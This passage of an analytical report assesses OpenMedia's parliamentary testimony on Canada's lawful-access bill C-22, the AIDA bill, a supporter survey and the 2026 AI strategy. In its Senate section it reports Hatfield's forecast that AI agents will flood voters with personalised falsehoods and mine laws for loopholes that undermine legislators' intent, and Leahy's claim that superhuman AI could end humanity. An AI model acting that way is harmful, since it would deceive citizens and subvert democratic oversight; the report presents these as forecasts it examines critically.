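Hatfield also compared the bill to putting cameras and microphones in every home. Jacques Ramsay, a Liberal MP, objected that companies would hold the data and that the government would need a court order to see it, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security's *Evidence, Number 040* (2026). The comparison did leave out the court order, but that order controls who sees the data, and Hatfield also objected to collecting it. Roman Baber, a Conservative MP, argued that collection could itself be illegal. If the police tell a gym to hold on to someone's bag, he said, they have seized the bag even if nobody opens it. The courts would have to decide whether metadata is like the bag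 under the Charter's protection against unreasonable search and seizure.

Hatfield told MPs that OpenMedia did not take "a dollar from big tech" and that its budget came from small donations. His account left out its business donors, which have included Twitter, internet providers and virtual private network (VPN) companies. Internet and VPN companies might have to comply with C-22, so their donations were relevant to the committee.

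Hatfield testified the day after the MPs' deadline for proposing amendments. OpenMedia had submitted its written brief on 15 May, but it was still waiting for translation when he testified, so MPs had not received it.

### What the text permits

The House cut the maximum retention period from a year to six months and added a clause limiting compelled decryption. On 16 June, opposition MPs spent eight and a half hours debating two or three amendments. The government then obtained a motion that left the committee half an hour for debate, and MPs voted on nearly 100 remaining amendments without discussing them. The Conservatives said this silenced them. Anthony Housefather, a Liberal, replied that committees usually deal with an amendment in about ten minutes and that this one could easily have finished, according to *Evidence, Number 045* (2026) from the House of Commons Standing Committee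 on Public Safety and National Security. The House passed the bill on 18 June.

Neither change met Hatfield's objections. He had already rejected a retention period half as long. He had also told MPs that a ban on breaking encryption would miss the point, because a company can get around encryption without breaking it. An order could make a provider copy a message before the sender's phone encrypts it or after the recipient's phone decrypts it. He compared this to a working lock on a door that the law requires you to leave open. He said, however, that barring any order that had the effect of circumventing encryption "would do some work".

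The amended definition of a systemic vulnerability also excluded risks that affect only people subject to a warrant. Geist argued that this could allow orders to build access into a service, since the government could say that only suspects would be exposed. Hatfield also criticized the version he testified on for letting the minister impose any core provider's duties on any other provider, with less public notice, and for letting cabinet redefine any term in the act by regulation. Courts can strike down a regulation that contradicts the law it was made under, so cabinet probably could not remove the safeguards entirely by redefining terms. But when an order is secret, the company that receives it may be the only one able to challenge it.

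When asked whether the bill allowed more than the minister said he intended, Hatfield answered, "Intentions don't matter." He was concerned about what a later government could do under the same text, and he was right to set the minister's assurances aside on that point. He didn't accuse the minister of planning to abuse the powers on the first day.

### Whether companies can build access safely

Better drafting would not settle whether a company can give police access to its service without making it less secure for everyone else. That depends partly on the service. A provider that already holds the keys to its customers' data mainly needs a safe way to find and deliver the right records. The provider of an end-to-end encrypted service doesn't hold those keys, so it would have to add software that can capture messages on a customer's phone. Even if police used the software on only one suspect,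 the company or anyone who stole it could use it on any customer.

Hatfield's main evidence was that Chinese state hackers exploited CALEA's back doors in 2024 to compromise the largest American telecom companies, affecting more than a million people. He added that the FBI had found in February 2026 that the same back doors had led to breaches of its own systems. These cases are good evidence that foreign spies will target wiretap systems, but weaker evidence that every such system must fail, and they involved telecom networks, not encrypted messaging apps. His argument is strongest for services like Signal, whose vice-president Udbhav Tiwari told MPs that it would leave Canada rather than betray its users. It is weaker for phone companies, which have had to support wiretaps since the 1990s, yet he wanted MPs to strike most of Part 2 for both.

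A simpler risk is that hackers can steal metadata once a company stores it. Strong security would reduce that risk, but under the bill, a company that deliberately collects very little would have to start collecting more. Burchill told senators in November that a provider whose business model doesn't include collecting metadata "becomes problematic" for the bill's goals (Geist, 2026, *Doubling Down on Metadata*).

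### The Senate and the November letter

By November OpenMedia was asking for less than Hatfield had in June. It testified to the Senate's national security committee on 16 November and delivered a petition with 12,935 signatures the same week, according to OpenMedia. On 19 November OpenMedia and 25 other organisations and experts wrote to Prime Minister Mark Carney, asking him to back two amendments. One would remove the power to require metadata on all users, and the other would forbid any order to access, intercept or circumvent end-to-end encrypted communications. They also wanted judges to authorise every obligation and the orders to be public by default.

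The letter appealed to Carney's own priorities by warning that C-22 could endanger both the EU decision that lets personal data flow freely from Europe to Canada and his ambition to make Canada the EU's first associate member. In an accompanying statement, Hatfield said Europe would refuse closer economic ties with a country whose apps "can be secretly forced to backdoor their services". This was shrewder than repeating the privacy case to a government that had already rejected it, though the EU's reaction is hard to predict.

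Police witnesses wanted no further changes. According to *No Compromise* (Geist, 2026), they rejected a shorter retention period and a requirement that obligations be "necessary and proportionate". The Senate committee added that requirement anyway, by 10 votes to 2, and tightened the definition of a systemic vulnerability, but it kept the exclusion for people under a warrant. It also voted down a proposal to limit retention to metadata that companies already collect. Officials had said this limit would undermine a key goal of the bill, citing signals between phones and cell towers as an example of data they wanted kept. The next day, a motion to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie.

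On 3 December Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed that no provider should have to decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection under Part 2. The Senate rejected the proposal 49 to 13. Supporters of the bill had a reasonable ground for opposing it, because its wording would also have covered companies that hold their own keys. But Senator Tony Dean argued both that it would erode lawful access and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. Asked how both could be true, he replied, "I obviously believe it can" (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). Dean's inconsistency about what an encryption safeguard would change gives Hatfield good reason to want one in the text.

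The Senate then passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, without either of the amendments in OpenMedia's letter. On 5 December 2026, C-22 was returning to the House with the Senate's changes. The government supported eight of the committee's eleven amendments but opposed the "necessary and proportionate" test, which Geist considers the most important of them.

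## Artificial intelligence: from AIDA to the defence of democracy

### AIDA and the case for waiting

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the AI half of Bill C-27, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but the text introduced in 2022 left "high-impact" to be defined in future regulations. Champagne, the industry minister, later gave MPs a list of systems he had in mind. Sam Andrey of the Dais, a Toronto think tank, noted that the list included facial recognition used by police. He said the bill would have covered the companies that built such systems but not the public servants who operated them, according to the House of Commons transcript.

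In his November 2023 testimony on the bill, Hatfield called AIDA "frankly undercooked". He said the government had skipped the public consultation that even moderately important bills normally get. He also objected that ISED, the innovation ministry, would police an industry it also sponsored, and would be tempted "to look the other way on shady practices". If Canada legislated before larger and more cautious jurisdictions, he argued, it could become an "AI dumping ground" for practices that the US and the EU did not permit. He worried that ISED was rushing in order to keep Canadian standards low. He gave no evidence of that motive, and Andrey, who also thought the bill needed a lot of work, told the same meeting that he saw no malice in it.

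Hatfield asked MPs to take AIDA out of C-27 and send it back for a full consultation. If they couldn't do that, he wanted the AI commissioner to report to Parliament instead of ISED, and MPs to review the law within two years. When a Conservative MP asked the witnesses to rate AIDA out of ten, Hatfield rated it "between a three and an undeciphered symbol", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The other witnesses gave it between one and three. Hatfield added that AIDA would make a great white paper to consult on.

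That week, Champagne told reporters at Britain's AI safety conference that the risk was "doing too little, not too much", a remark Hatfield quoted. Alexandre Shee, an executive at an AI company, later urged the committee to pass AIDA with significant amendments. He wanted companies to disclose how they collect and label training data, work that he said makes up 80% of the work in AI and is sometimes done by badly paid children. MPs could have made a change like that without starting again.

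Hatfield argued that if generative AI was mostly hype there was no hurry, and that if it was powerful a rushed law would be a tremendous mistake. This leaves out the harm a powerful technology can do while a country has no rules for it. The dumping-ground argument has a similar flaw, because a company looking for lax rules would prefer a country with no AI law to one with a weak law. It also assumed that the US would be stricter than Canada, but by August 2025 OpenMedia was telling its supporters that the US had refused to regulate AI meaningfully.

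C-27 died when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that Canadian technology companies had criticised AIDA as potentially more restrictive than the EU's AI Act, the opposite of what Hatfield feared. Nearly two years later, AIDA has not been replaced. The government is relying on narrower bills: C-34, which would make chatbot companies act "responsibly", according to *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (The Canadian Press, 2026), and a privacy bill that *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes as long-awaited. Hatfield doesn't deserve much of the blame, since MPs never split C-27 as he asked. But his second choice, an imperfect AIDA with an independent commissioner and an early review, would probably have protected Canadians better than no AI law.

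### The 2025 survey

OpenMedia had asked MPs to slow down in 2023, but two years later it was pressing a reluctant government for rules. Geist (2026) recalled in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, thought the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. In August 2025 OpenMedia surveyed its supporters and got 3,020 responses. That November, Hatfield and his colleague Jenna Fung reported in a submission to Solomon (OpenMedia, 2025) that 64% favoured an EU-style system with stricter rules for riskier uses, 61% wanted rules in place before companies release new models, and 95% wanted tighter rules for high-risk industries. Only 10% favoured leaving the industry to regulate itself.

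These figures describe OpenMedia's more active supporters rather than Canadians in general. People chose whether to answer, and about one in eighty of the 240,000 people in OpenMedia's community did. More responses would not have fixed this, because people who skip such a survey probably care or worry less about AI.

The form was also campaign material. OpenMedia headed it "Take Action" and wrote in the introduction that AI had "steadily infiltrated our everyday lives". Just before asking people which kind of regulation they wanted, it told them that the government had drafted AIDA without meaningful public input. It also misdated C-27 to 2024 instead of 2022. The 95% result is the least informative, because someone who accepts that an industry is "particularly high risk" has little reason to oppose stricter rules for it.

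OpenMedia did ask about one trade-off, whether respondents would still require creators' permission for AI training if that slowed down Canadian AI, and 84% said yes. Only 77% had insisted on permission in an earlier question that mentioned no drawback, probably because that question offered compromises, such as paying creators, and the later one didn't.

The submission repeatedly refers to the respondents as "Canadians". In *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*, Fung likewise reported finding that "Canadians are more concerned about AI's risks than its benefits". The submission cites two outside surveys that are better evidence of general unease. Leger found that 85% of Canadians thought governments should regulate AI tools, and KPMG found that 79% were concerned about bad outcomes. Neither figure shows that the public wants the EU's system in particular.

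### Refusing the questionnaire

In October 2025 the government gave the public 30 days to answer a questionnaire on its new AI strategy. Hatfield and Fung told Solomon that OpenMedia and many of its partners were boycotting "the biased questions of an anonymous, opaque consultation process". They instead sent the minister their survey results and a long list of recommendations, including opt-in consent before companies train AI on personal data or copyrighted work, visible labels on AI-generated content, and environmental assessments before any new data centre gets approval.

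Many others also disliked the consultation, and more than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against it. Laidlaw, the University of Calgary law professor, told senators that people had criticised it "for good reason" because it was so hurried. The complaint about biased questions was probably fair too, though OpenMedia's own form was just as clearly biased the other way. Other critics took part anyway, including the Canadian Internet Society, a volunteer group that advocates for affordable and secure internet access. Its chair, Brent Arnold, later said its submission "was read by a bot". OpenMedia's decision to stay out made its protest clear, but it also gave officials an easy reason not to count its supporters.

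Civil society groups then set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which took submissions from 21 January to 15 March 2026, from notes of neighbourhood discussions to expert analyses, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026). The organisers promised to publish the submissions and share them with the government. In a statement for the launch, Hatfield said the government was putting business interests ahead of AI's effects on human rights, the environment and "democratic integrity". An open call like this can turn up harms that a government questionnaire doesn't cover, but it can't measure how many people share a view, because a consultation founded in protest will mostly attract people who agree with the protest.

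### The 2026 strategy

The government published its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Mark Carney said it would build trust so that Canadians could use AI "safely and with confidence" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The strategy contained no plan for a general AI law. Geist thought the government could justify dropping an EU-style act, because few other countries had copied the EU and the EU was struggling to carry out its law. He found the lack of clear transparency requirements harder to understand, and he doubted that privacy and online safety bills would deal with AI in hiring or policing. Taylor Owen, a McGill University researcher who sat on the government's AI task force, called the document "an AI adoption strategy" in *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (Osman, 2026).

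Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, was happier with it. He said that good rules take time and that the government should not rush. Hatfield made a similar argument for delay to MPs in 2023. Its weakness is that people who want few rules can use it indefinitely.

This time, OpenMedia took part in the government's follow-up consultation on AI transparency. It welcomed the two-month process but warned against treating disclosure as the answer to every problem, according to Fung's summary for OpenMedia (2026). Telling people that an AI system made a decision about them does little good if they can't challenge it, so OpenMedia asked for a right to appeal to a human. It also repeated Hatfield's objection to AIDA's commissioner, because Bill C-36, the new privacy bill, would give enforcement to a commission inside a ministry whose main interest, in OpenMedia's view,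 is promoting investment in AI.

### A warning to the Senate

Hatfield told the Senate communications committee on 15 April 2026 that AI would destroy Canadian democracy unless the country built systems strong enough to resist it. The senators had just heard Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, say that AI smarter than humans could drive humanity extinct. Hatfield said his argument was about "the AI we have today, once widely used in predictable ways", and did not depend on believing Leahy's claim.

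He expected AI agents to start by flooding voters and governments with plausible false content, much as attackers bring down a website by overloading it with traffic. Later, more sophisticated AI would search "obscure corners of our laws and regulations" for ways to undermine what legislators intended. Elections and consultations would continue, but citizens would no longer meaningfully take part and the government would no longer listen. The prediction about laws and regulations goes beyond his own premise because it assumes that AI will improve.

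His main statistic was that AI was producing 52% of new internet content, up from less than 10% before ChatGPT. It came from a 2025 estimate by the search-marketing firm Graphite, which counted only articles. Graphite ran a sample of English-language web pages through detection software, which can misclassify both human and AI writing. It also found that the AI share had stopped rising in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Hatfield's remark that "this is just the beginning". The amount of AI text on the web is weak evidence of how much of it people read, and weaker evidence of whether it changes their politics.

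Hatfield also cited Solomon's consultation as evidence. The minister's office had reported 11,300 responses but had not asked for identifying details, so nobody could tell how many came from real Canadians rather than AI agents. The office then used AI tools to condense the responses. Hatfield said "we simply don't know" whether any human in government had read a single word of them.

Senator Farah Mohamed, who had not heard about this, asked whether the minister had relied entirely on AI. Arnold, who was on the same panel, replied that Geist had put the published submissions through several chatbots and got very different recommendations from the government's, according to the Senate of Canada transcript. The difference is a good reason to distrust the official summary, but it doesn't settle whether officials read the submissions themselves. Hatfield also did not point to any response that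 an AI agent had written, so the consultation shows only that the government left itself open to fake submissions.

Senator Donna Dasko doubted his account, telling him, "I don't get it." She said that Canada regulates almost every aspect of its elections and that people still get much of their campaign news from television, radio and newspapers. Hatfield replied that he did not expect AI to get into voting machines. He was worried about what people learn between elections, when agents working for foreign states, scammers or even Canadian parties could aim personalised falsehoods at individual voters. This claim was narrower than his opening one, but more believable. When Dasko asked what should change in the way Canada runs elections, he returned to his general recommendations, none of which was about election rules.

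Mohamed had spoken that morning with young people who thought AI could strengthen democracy by making it easier to find information and participate. Hatfield largely agreed, telling her that AI did not have to destroy democracy but that the details mattered. He said AI could explain the Senate to someone who knew nothing about it, but it could also subtly shift opinions, or misdescribe Canadian institutions because its training data contains more about American ones.

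### Four proposals

Hatfield mostly proposed strengthening public institutions rather than restricting AI developers. The proposal that most directly targeted technology companies was a law requiring platforms to open up their algorithms and give users a real choice over them. In his prepared text, *the need to prepare Canada’s democratic systems for the age of AI*, Hatfield (2026) called it a mistake to have let platforms that maximise engagement become people's main means of communication. He wanted to correct this before platforms combine those algorithms with the conversational skill of AI agents.

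He also asked the government to publish its contracts and consultations in machine-readable formats and to answer access-to-information requests in a reasonable time. He argued that when officials are slow to release facts, AI disinformation that looks more complete will fill the gap. Of his proposals, this one depends least on his forecast, because late and incomplete disclosure is a problem with or without AI.

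Hatfield proposed cryptographic signatures for journalism. A news organisation would sign each article or picture with a secret key, and a reader's software would check the signature against a matching public key. The check would fail if anyone had altered the file. Hatfield stressed that the signature would record where a story came from, not government approval. But he overstated the protection when he told Dasko that a real picture could carry metadata that "cannot be replicated by AI". A good signature is very hard to forge, but someone can still photograph a fake image on a screen with a camera that signs its pictures. Many genuine pictures will also have no signature, so a missing one wouldn't prove that a picture was fake.

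His most ambitious idea was a public platform for verified residents, which he proposed as a replacement for easily faked messages. It would limit flooding, because someone with a thousand AI agents would still count as one resident. But it would not show who wrote the words, since a verified Canadian could still paste in an AI's text.

Hatfield said Estonia had "led the way" on this. When Senator Dawn Arnold asked what Canada could learn from it, he said he was "not a deep expert" on the system. His understanding was that Estonians use their digital ID to get in and can then take part without attaching it to their opinions. This separation is the feature that matters most for privacy, and he hedged his description of it. Arnold asked whether Estonians also used the ID to vote, and he said he would have to check. They have done so since 2005, so this was a weak answer from someone recommending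 the Estonian model to a parliamentary committee.

The proposal is also in some tension with his opposition to ID checks on social media. Hatfield told senators that ID should give access to a service without gathering data about the person, but a government could design an age check on the same principle. The proposal differs more clearly from those checks in that people could ignore a consultation platform and lose little, whereas many would find it hard to give up the everyday services that C-34 may cover. But they would lose little only if MPs kept reading messages from people who chose not to verify themselves.
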